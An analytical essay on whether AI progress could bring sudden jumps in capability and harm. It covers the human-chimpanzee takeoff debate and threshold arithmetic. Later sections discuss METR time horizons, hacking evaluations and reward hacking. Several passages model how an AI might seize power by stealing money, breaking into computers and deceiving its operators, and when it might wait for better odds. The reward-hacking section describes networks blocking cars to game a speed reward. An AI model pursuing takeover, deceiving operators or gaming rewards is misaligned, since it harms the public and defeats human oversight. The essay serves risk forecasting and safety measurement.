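In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, written before the 2021 exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks Christiano's reply into two questions: whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He is 50 percent confident that the answer to the first is yes and 30 percent confident for the second, and he calls both figures very rough.

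To answer the question about chimpanzees, he considers why no other animal has anything like human culture.

| Possible main reason | Ngo's confidence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use to animals whose reasoning and social skills are below human level | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Christiano is right |
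| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | A jump is more likely |

Some evidence supports the view that culture is of little use at first. Experiments suggest that its usefulness rises steeply as animals copy one another more accurately, and it may also be more useful in larger groups. Selection for language may also have been weak, because an animal with a talent for it gains little without listeners, and listeners need some protection against lies. But many animals help one another despite similar obstacles, often starting with relatives, and Ngo finds it odd that culture would not have begun the same way if it was so valuable.

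Ngo looks to developers' record to judge whether they will do better than evolution. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, yet neural networks are now the basis of the whole field. Developers also set a training task rather than design a modern model in detail, and training shapes the model in ways they only partly understand. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that wider skills would follow. Developers who work this way could, like evolution, select for one thing and get another.

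If the two answers are independent, there is only a 15 percent chance that both are yes, which leaves an 85 percent chance that Christiano's reply fails somewhere. One reader made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that an argument this detailed leaves out most of what matters, and that with each step he becomes less confident that it is even about the right thing. The percentages are best read as a record of how unsure he was. Readers also disagreed about which side a yes on the chimpanzees would help, since if a simple change could transform a chimpanzee, one might also transform an AI.

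Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks that Ngo asked the wrong question. In the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, he imagines a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it unusually fast. Anyone who measured only the algebra would see a sudden jump, but it would appear because the physicist had not tried to learn algebra before, not because he had been learning it badly. Shah says that evolution likewise "wasn't trying" to produce culture in chimpanzees, so its absence was not a failure. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether developers are clumsy, because even clumsy ones will make gradual progress if they keep choosing whichever model is more useful. To expect a jump, one would have to show that they are not selecting for intelligence at all.

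Shah states Christiano's argument more accurately than Ngo does. But GPT-3 partly meets his demand, because predicting text is not the same as being useful, and an ability nobody was measuring could appear during training. Christiano accepts that this happens in individual training runs but denies that it happens to the field as a whole, where many companies compare many models.

### Brains or societies?

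So far both sides have mostly treated the difference between humans and chimpanzees as one between individual minds, but Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that it is largely one between societies. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and beat them at some video games. But they lack symbolic language and technology that improves with each generation, both of which people have. Vinding calls these steps from zero to one. Early humans probably had much the same potential to learn physics as people do today, but nobody around them could teach it.

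The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, which a reader summarises in the comments on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. European explorers repeatedly met with disaster in places where local hunter-gatherers knew how to live. Some small, isolated populations lost the ability to make complex things such as boats, though their brains had not changed. Henrich proposes a feedback loop between culture and genes. Cooking, for example, allowed smaller stomachs and larger brains, which made more culture possible. The stone tools fit this account reasonably well, since they stayed simple long after brains had begun to grow.

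If Henrich is right, a tripling of brain size does not by itself explain how humans reached the moon. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* concludes that humanity's leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, so a species had a great deal to gain once it could reliably pass on its knowledge. AI developers, by contrast, don't start from nothing with each new model.

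This explanation is also uncertain. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that a trait caused humanity's rise just because modern humans have an unusual amount of it. *The cultural evolution of technology* lists basic unknowns, including how accurately people copy one another outside the laboratory and whether they need to understand why a technique works. Cantlon (2024) doubts that any one "silver bullet" could account for abilities as different as language, mathematics and toolmaking. This doubt applies equally to explanations based on culture alone and to Yudkowsky's idea that a single core of generality explains all these abilities.

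Vinding also argues that steps from zero to one cannot be repeated. People can discover evolution by natural selection only once, and later biologists can only refine the theory. An AI might be much better at science than people are, but the gap between it and us could not be like the gap between us and animals with no science at all. This is a good reason to think that people will understand a superintelligence better than chimpanzees understand people. It is less reassuring about harm, because a difference of degree can be enough to win a conflict, as when an army with rifles destroys one with muskets.

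Vinding also uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after a millionfold increase in computing power. If other skills are similar, AIs will take years to pass through the human range, and people will have time to notice. He admits that chess is only one game. In Go, programs went from strong amateur play to beating a world champion within a few years.

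Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the cultural argument. They write that the arrival of language and science may have transformed human life without being a threshold for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. A language model learns from text people have accumulated over thousands of years. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that the same computing power and code would have achieved little in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from.

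Some other missing piece might still have the same effect. Besides long-term memory, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the ability to keep learning after training. A comment on *Foom and doom 1* proposes an equivalent of the brain regions beneath the cortex, which developers could attach to a language model. These are reasonable guesses, but the primate comparison does little to support them. Human history suggests at most that our ancestors once lacked something important, which doesn't show whether today's AIs do.

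### What carries over

The comparison supports a jump in capability only if a small change could suddenly make an AI competent in many new fields. Yudkowsky's point about genes makes this plausible, and Christiano has not ruled it out. But the best candidate for such a change in humans is the ability to build on other people's knowledge, and AIs already have much of that ability.

A jump in consequences doesn't require an equally large jump in ability. Between the last ice age and the Apollo program, what people could do together grew far more than individual minds changed. Harm can also grow faster than ability. Yudkowsky's example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed about 3,000 people without anyone first having to kill a few hundred with a smaller plane.

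Christiano's reply is compatible with this kind of jump, because he predicts gradual change only in what developers select for, which is usefulness. He says other features of a technology often change rapidly. But many harmful abilities are also useful ones. An AI that can find security flaws for a company can find them for a thief, so its capacity for this kind of harm should grow along with its usefulness.

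Events since 2021 have mostly supported Christiano's view on usefulness. He predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming long before any catastrophe. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though it is still worse than good human researchers at some open-ended work. He guessed that OpenAI's Codex might start at under $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most about $320 million by 2026. AI coding tools now earn billions. He also expected yearly investment in AI research to reach something like trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on AI, mostly on computing.

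An AI can be worth a lot before it matches humans at everything, which counts against the version of the comparison in which weaker AIs are as useless to an employer as a chimpanzee. It doesn't rule out a later jump, and Yudkowsky had said that he would not be very surprised if Codex either stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano's main forecast is also still open. He and Yudkowsky agreed that world economic growth of 10 percent a year, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, and nothing close to that has happened.

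Ngo suggests in a footnote that AIs might be so useful despite their gaps because people can fill them in. A programmer checks the code and handles whatever the model gets wrong, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. A criminal can fill the gaps too, so harm from people who misuse AI should also grow gradually. But an AI that turned against people in general would have nobody to make up for its weaknesses, unless it could pay or trick someone into helping. It might accomplish nothing until the weakest of the abilities it needed was good enough, so the primate comparison is still fair in this case. Companies are already trying to sell AIs that can work without help, though, so people will see many of the weaknesses before they disappear.

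## How can steady progress produce a sudden jump in harm?

Steady progress can bring a sudden change in at least four ways. A process may begin to sustain itself, a system may become reliable enough to finish a long plan, it may gain the last ability it lacked, or one side in a contest may overtake the other. Simple arithmetic shows how abrupt each change would be, and several would be less abrupt than people who cite these mechanisms suppose.

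### Chain reactions

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split then leads to an average of k splits in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the expected total number of splits, including the first, is 1/(1 − k).

| k | Expected total from one event | Size of the chain after 1,000 generations |
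|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 10 | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1/23,000 of the first |
| 1.01 | no limit | 21,000 times the first |

Raising k from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total from 50 to 100. Raising it by another 0.02, to 1.01, crosses the threshold above which the reaction grows until it runs out of fuel or something else stops it. Adding a little more uranium is enough to cause this change. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the neutrons themselves behave the same way above the threshold as below it.

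These figures are averages, and individual chains vary enormously. Suppose each event causes a random number of others, following the Poisson distribution used for independent rare events. At a k of 1.01, about 98 percent of the chains that start from a single event still die out. This hardly matters in a reactor, which contains vast numbers of neutrons, but it would matter for something rare, such as an AI that copies itself from one computer to another. Several outbreaks could die out even though k had passed 1. Below the threshold, a few very long chains provide some warning. About one in 60 exceeds 1,000 events when k is 0.99, compared with roughly one in 100,000 when k is 0.9.

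Richard Ngo applied similar arithmetic to culture in his essay on the takeoff debate. If each person teaches a skill to one learner, who has a 90 percent chance of copying it correctly, the skill reaches ten people on average before it is lost. At 95 percent it reaches twenty. This small improvement doubles the skill's reach, but the skill is still lost eventually. A threshold appears only when people teach more than one learner. If everyone teaches two learners, each with a 45 percent chance of success, each person passes the skill to an average of 0.9 others (k = 0.9) and it dies out. At 55 percent, k is 1.1 and the skill can spread.

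Ngo's percentages are only an illustration. For support, he cites a simulation from *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012), which instead follows a group's whole stock of skills. The group starts with two of the ten skills it can invent from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents a skill, combines two, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland varied the chance of a loss from 20 to 70 percent, on the assumption that better copying means fewer losses. Above 50 percent, culture did not accumulate. At 50 percent it accumulated a little, and at 40 percent the skills were far more numerous and complex. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variation in their overall measure of cumulative culture.

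Much of this threshold follows from how Lewis and Laland built their model. Each step adds or removes a skill, so the stock of skills tends to shrink if more than half the steps are losses and can grow if fewer are. Losses still mattered most when they varied the four rates independently. But they point out that nobody has measured how faithfully different species copy one another, so the model can't show that our ancestors crossed such a threshold.

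Crossing the threshold did not guarantee explosive growth either. With losses at 40 percent, groups that devoted half their creative steps to new inventions levelled off at fewer than 80 skills. Groups that devoted a sixth to invention and the rest to combining and modifying what they had reached several hundred skills, and their growth kept accelerating.

In another model, from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the threshold is a copying fidelity of about 85 percent if most individuals already learn from others, but close to 100 percent if most start out learning alone. The model's assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to social learning, which may exaggerate the effect. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that learners who copy by trial and error may preserve a skill better than those who imitate precisely, because real surroundings vary.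 Teaching someone to catch a fish is also easier than teaching them to build a house, so each skill could cross its own threshold at a different time while culture as a whole grew smoothly.

AIs that improve AIs might form a chain reaction too. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modelled this in 2023, and Scott Alexander described the model on Astral Codex Ten. In one rough calculation, 20,000 human researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that by the time AIs can do the research themselves, a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it, which would do that work in about two weeks, although Davidson estimates that the first doubling would take about a month.

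The outcome depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as productive, but the next takes 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the total time never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.75), or four months, however many doublings there are. In practice, progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals get longer and the AIs manage only four doublings in the first year. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is when the work required exactly doubles each time, which keeps the intervals constant.

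Davidson also allows for bottlenecks, such as training runs that take months, chip factories, and tasks that researchers must do in a fixed order. He uses a standard economic formula for how well one input can replace another. With two equally important inputs, AI labour L and computing hardware C, the formula is

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that a shortage of one input holds back the other. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5. If both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases, output can never more than quadruple, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. His full model has dozens of other parameters and lets hardware grow, so it still usually produces an explosion. Alexander found that he could prevent one by making the bottlenecks severe enough, but thought this took values that don't match real-world economics.

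The explosion in Davidson's model is continuous. He expected about three years to pass between AIs that could do 20 percent of human jobs and AIs that could do all of them, with superintelligence probably arriving within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

### Plans with many steps

If a plan has n steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

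| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An AI that improves from 80 to 90 percent reliability on each step still fails at a 20-step plan nearly nine times out of ten. If it then improves to 99 percent, it usually succeeds. The number of completed plans would therefore stay low for a long time and then rise sharply.

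The change looks less abrupt if we count mistakes. To go from 90 to 99 percent reliability per step, an AI has to make a tenth as many mistakes, which may be hard. For any long plan, raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22, or roughly four and a half halvings. If developers halve the error rate every six months, that takes a little over two years. The length of plan that an AI can finish half the time also grows smoothly, from about 7 steps at 90 percent reliability to 69 at 99 percent, which may help explain the steady growth in the task lengths that METR measures.

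The formula assumes that steps fail independently, and they often don't. An AI might succeed at every step on 80 percent of the networks it attacks and fail at every step on the rest. Its average reliability per step would be 80 percent, so the formula would predict that it completes about 1 percent of 20-step attacks, but it would actually complete 80 percent.

It also assumes that one failure ruins the plan. If an AI can notice a failed step and retry it once, its reliability on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 12 to 82 percent. So a modest new skill, checking its own work, could have the same effect as a tenfold reduction in errors. But many harmful steps can't be retried unnoticed. A failed break-in may alert the network's owner, and someone who refuses a bribe may call the police.

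### Missing pieces

A feat that requires several abilities becomes possible only when an AI acquires the last of them. Suppose a feat requires five abilities, and an AI acquires four of them after one, two, three and four years but the fifth only after nine. From year four until year nine, it has four of the five abilities but can't perform the feat at all.

The more abilities an AI needs to cause harm, the less notice people would get once only one is missing. If five abilities arrive at random times over a decade, the last comes after 8.3 years on average, 1.7 years after the one before it. With ten abilities, the last comes after 9.1 years, but the average gap before it shrinks to 11 months. A long wait for the last ability isn't necessarily reassuring, because the others can keep improving in the meantime. By the time an AI finally gained a reliable long-term memory, it might be far better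 at hacking and persuasion than it needed to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a company which found the last missing piece might pull far ahead of its competitors. But this produces a jump only if the last piece arrives quickly. Suppose success is the product of five abilities, each scored from 0 to 1. With four at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the result is 0.07. Raising the weakest to 0.9 brings the result to 0.59, nine times as much. If that improvement takes four years, though, success rises steadily over the whole period. Memory, for instance, could improve by degrees, with an AI remembering an hour of work, then a day, then a month.

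How suddenly harm rises also depends on whether the abilities come from a common source. If hacking, persuasion and scientific research all improve as models become more generally intelligent, they may become dangerous within months of one another. If they develop separately, people will have time to study an AI that is dangerous in one respect and harmless in others.

### Contests

Overthrowing humanity would be a contest, so the outcome would depend on how strong each side was relative to the other. Chess players have a formula for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and FIDE, the international chess federation, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables it uses. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

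1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Players 400 points behind can expect to score about 9 percent, and players 200 points behind 24 percent. Equal players score 50 percent each. With a lead of 200 points a player scores 76 percent, and with 400 points 91 percent. Plotted against the rating gap, this makes an S-curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

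Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic uses chess to argue that steady progress can have sudden effects. He writes that chess programs have gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000, and to lose 90 percent ten years later.

The formula gives a slower change. A player needs a lead of about 382 points to score 90 percent, so falling from 90 percent to 10 percent requires a swing of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that would take about 15 years. In ten years, the grandmaster's score would fall only from about 81 percent to 19 percent.

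Jones also puts the period when grandmasters beat computers too late. At the end of 2000, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 2,607. To score 90 percent against it, a grandmaster would have needed a rating of nearly 2,990, about a hundred points above the highest any human has reached. That July, the program Deep Junior scored four and a half points in nine games against grandmasters.

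A grandmaster rated 2,500 was rated above the best program on the list in 1990, which had 2,138 points, and below the best one in 2006, which had 2,902. That gain of 764 points in 16 years is almost exactly what the formula predicts. The close agreement is partly luck, since the Swedish list and FIDE's ratings come from different groups of players and are only roughly comparable.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in chess programs' performance between 1984 and 2018 worth at least ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years, and part of it came from testing programs on faster computers. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, computers took about 49 years to get from beginner level to better than any human. So Jones is right that the balance between human and computer can shift much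 faster than the programs' whole history would suggest, but against a single grandmaster the shift still took about a third of that history.

How suddenly a contest between AIs and people would turn therefore depends on how fast the rating gap changes. If AIs gained 500 points a year on their human opponents, the same swing would take 18 months. No such rating exists for conflict with humanity, and chess differs from real conflict in several ways. For example, chess players start with equal forces, whereas people would start with the power stations, the armies and the ability to switch computers off. That kind of head start can make up for a lot of skill. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 because it played each game without one of its knights.

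The S-curve also implies that the weaker side sometimes wins. Ignoring draws, an AI 400 points behind would win about one contest in eleven, and if ten such AIs acted independently, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one won. If AIs were willing to try at bad odds, we should expect a series of failed attempts first and perhaps an early success. An AI that waited for better odds would give less warning.

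### Why harm may still rise gradually

Total harm can grow smoothly even when each target's defences fail suddenly. Suppose that a thousand companies each have defences that fail once attackers reach a certain level of skill, and that these levels are spread evenly from low to high. The number of victims then rises in proportion to the attackers' skill. Most fraud and hacking with AI would probably grow this way, because the targets differ so much. But harm could jump if the targets share a weakness. If all thousand companies run the same software, one newly discovered flaw could expose them together.

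Defenders improve as well. The chess formula depends only on the gap between the two sides, so if attackers gain 50 points a year and defenders gain 40, the swing from 10 to 90 percent takes 76 years instead of 15. AI can help people find software flaws to repair as well as to exploit. However, a defender who finds a flaw still has to get everyone to install the repair, because an attacker needs only one target without it.

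Unfinished plans can also do damage. As an AI improves at a 20-step plan that ends at the first failure, the average share of the steps it completes rises much more evenly than its chance of finishing.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing the plan | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 20% |
| 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 95% | 36% | 61% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

If every step does some harm, as in a series of thefts, total harm follows the last column and is already large early on. If only the final step is harmful, total harm follows the middle column. Most real plans probably fall between the two. An AI trying to seize power might have to steal money, break into computers and deceive its operators, and people could notice any of these even if the plan failed.

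Physical work takes time too. Alexander imagines someone taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, the Romans would need centuries to develop coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips before they could start on the aircraft. A superintelligent AI might likewise design a weapon in seconds and then wait years for the factories. Believers in a fast takeoff reply that it would find shortcuts, such as robots that build factories or microbes engineered to do the work. Nobody can settle this in advance, because it depends on what something much cleverer than us could invent. But the delay applies only to harm that needs new physical equipment. Attacking existing computer networks doesn't need any, nor does persuading people to do something destructive with equipment they already have.

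### Seeing a threshold before crossing it

A sudden outcome can be predictable. Nuclear engineers routinely start reactors, which means raising k to 1, the point where the reaction sustains itself. They place a steady source of neutrons in the core and count neutrons with detectors. While k is below 1, the chain reaction multiplies the source by 1/(1 − k), so the count is about 10 times what the source alone would give when k is 0.9, 20 times at 0.95 and 100 times at 0.99. Operators plot the inverse of the count as they add fuel or withdraw control rods. The inverse falls towards zero as k approaches 1, so they can extend the line to predict where k will reach 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used this method in 1942 as they built the first reactor layer by layer.

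Operators can still control a reactor that is just above the threshold. Most neutrons emerge almost instantly after a uranium atom splits, but about 0.65 percent come seconds or even a minute later. If k exceeds 1 by less than that, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for operators to respond. Slow training runs and chip factories might similarly limit how quickly AIs can improve AIs, for as long as progress depends on those runs and factories.

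Yudkowsky and Soares use bacteria to show the danger of not measuring growth. If the bacteria in a dish double every hour, the colony takes a day or two to become visible to the naked eye and only hours more to cover the dish. By the time anyone can see the colony, most of the time to respond has passed. But someone counting the cells under a microscope from the start would have seen them double every hour, and could have predicted when they would cover the dish.

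It is less clear what to count with AI, because capability has no agreed unit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI progress is a straight line on an index of many test scores but curves upwards on a graph of task lengths. If task length were a true linear measure of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. The post suggests that researchers may need a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature.

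Developers can measure some of the quantities in this section without such a theory. They can record an AI's error rate per step and whether it detects its errors, and test hacking, persuasion and memory separately. They can run attackers against defenders and rate both. They can track how much human and AI work each improvement to their software takes, which bears directly on whether AI research could become self-sustaining.

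A reactor operator knows that a chain reaction sustains itself once each fission triggers, on average, exactly one more. But nobody knows how many steps an AI takeover would need, which abilities it would require, or how large an advantage would make up for humanity's head start. Measurements can show that an AI is getting closer to these thresholds, and how quickly, but not how far away they are.

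## Do dangerous abilities and misbehaviour in AI models appear suddenly?

Researchers have years of measurements of what AI models can do and how they behave. Ability and behaviour can change separately. For example, a model might get steadily better at breaking into computers, but suddenly start doing so without being asked.

### Emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, language models seemed to acquire new skills in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The researchers argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If dangerous skills appeared this way, a company could train a somewhat larger model and discover only afterwards that it had a dangerous skill.

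In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores that count only perfect answers jump, while the probability a model gives to each correct piece of the answer rises smoothly.

Suppose a series of increasingly large models add numbers whose sums have ten digits. Each model gets more digits right than the one before, and its mistakes fall at random.

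| Digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums completely right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

If only fully correct answers count, the first three models seem unable to add, and three models later the problem is solved. Someone who counted correct digits instead would have seen performance improve in a straight line.

Schaeffer and his co-authors were right about prediction, and this is useful for safety because a smooth underlying measure can be used to detect a developing skill before anyone can use it. But the consequences may still arrive suddenly, because the harm to victims depends on whether the whole task succeeds. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a hacking program that gets past nine of ten defences steals nothing.

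Some jumps may be real. Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted this and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed this advice, using continuous measures, and still found discontinuous behaviour. Training can apparently change a network abruptly, but small models can't show whether a dangerous skill would appear abruptly in a large one.

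### The length of tasks

METR has tracked the abilities of AI models for longer than most groups. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success changes as the tasks take people longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and that an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

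Lee collected the first five estimates below in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
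| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR (2026) describes the trend from 2019 to 2025 as smooth, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. According to Faisal, it now doubles every 3.6 months.

The formula for long plans implies that halving an AI's error rate per step would be enough to double the length of the tasks it can complete. At the current pace of doubling, its success rate on any one long task would then rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 16 months, or 31 months at the earlier pace. That is quick, but anyone who tested new models every few months would see the rise happening.

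METR's data fit this picture only loosely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An AI's failures evidently depend largely on the particular task, rather than on bad luck at some step. An individual task can therefore go from impossible to easy between one model and the next while the average horizon grows smoothly. This makes the average a poor guide to when an AI will manage a particular harmful task.

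The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a jump. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The chart might look the same whether a model had twice the time horizon of its predecessor or no advantage.

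The overall growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

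A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always require the same improvement, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AIs as 30-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Yet in the table, models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, and only 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours. If Fithian is right, progress has sped up by more than METR's chart suggests.

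Time horizons depend on the tasks used to measure them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling every 4.8 months, about the same pace as METR's figures for those years, but puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours instead of 12. Real work seems to be considerably harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style horizons that forecasters infer from other benchmarks. For an 80 percent chance of success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI's horizon on tidy test problems may therefore greatly overstate the length of the plans, including harmful ones, that it could carry out in the world.

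Evidence from one company also suggests that progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that most of the acceleration comes from AI's contribution to the research, and none from faster growth in the computing power used for training. AI's contribution to AI research is an early form of the feedback that could lead to a runaway process, but so far it has made progress faster without causing a sudden jump.

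### A jump in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was a leap ahead of earlier models at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills that people often confuse: finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, for example to run code on somebody else's computer.

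Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index of exploitation ability. The leading models' scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview arrived in April with a score the trend predicted for November, about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's jump was real, but it amounted to months of ordinary progress rather than years.

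Some people had thought GPT-5.5 was just as good, partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests. Only newer, harder tests separated them. So a badly chosen measure can hide a jump in ability, as well as make one appear where there is none.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, a widely checked program that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

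The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it continued to improve on single hacking challenges and improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. One would expect this if the model had become somewhat more reliable at each step.

In one of the simulations, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. The skill may not have appeared suddenly, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of success would fail all 10 attempts about a third of the time, and a failed attempt might have completed most of the attack. AISI normally also counts the steps an AI completes, but it had not published Mythos Preview's average number of steps for Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI left the result out of its index.

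According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It remained unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump, since two models are too few to tell.

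### Exploiting a faulty reward

There is less evidence on misbehaviour, but some of the changes are much sharper. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. They trained AIs in four simulated environments using nine faulty rewards, each of which left out or misjudged something the designers wanted. They then made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the environment, and tracked performance on the true objective.

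| Environment | Faulty rewards | True objective suffered in larger networks | Suffered abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because some cars never finished their journeys.

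The change is probably abrupt because merging and blocking are separate strategies, with few useful strategies between them. As networks grow, the best blocking strategy they can find may improve gradually, but it affects their behaviour only once it earns more reward than merging. At that point, the reward may rise only slightly while the outcome people care about collapses.

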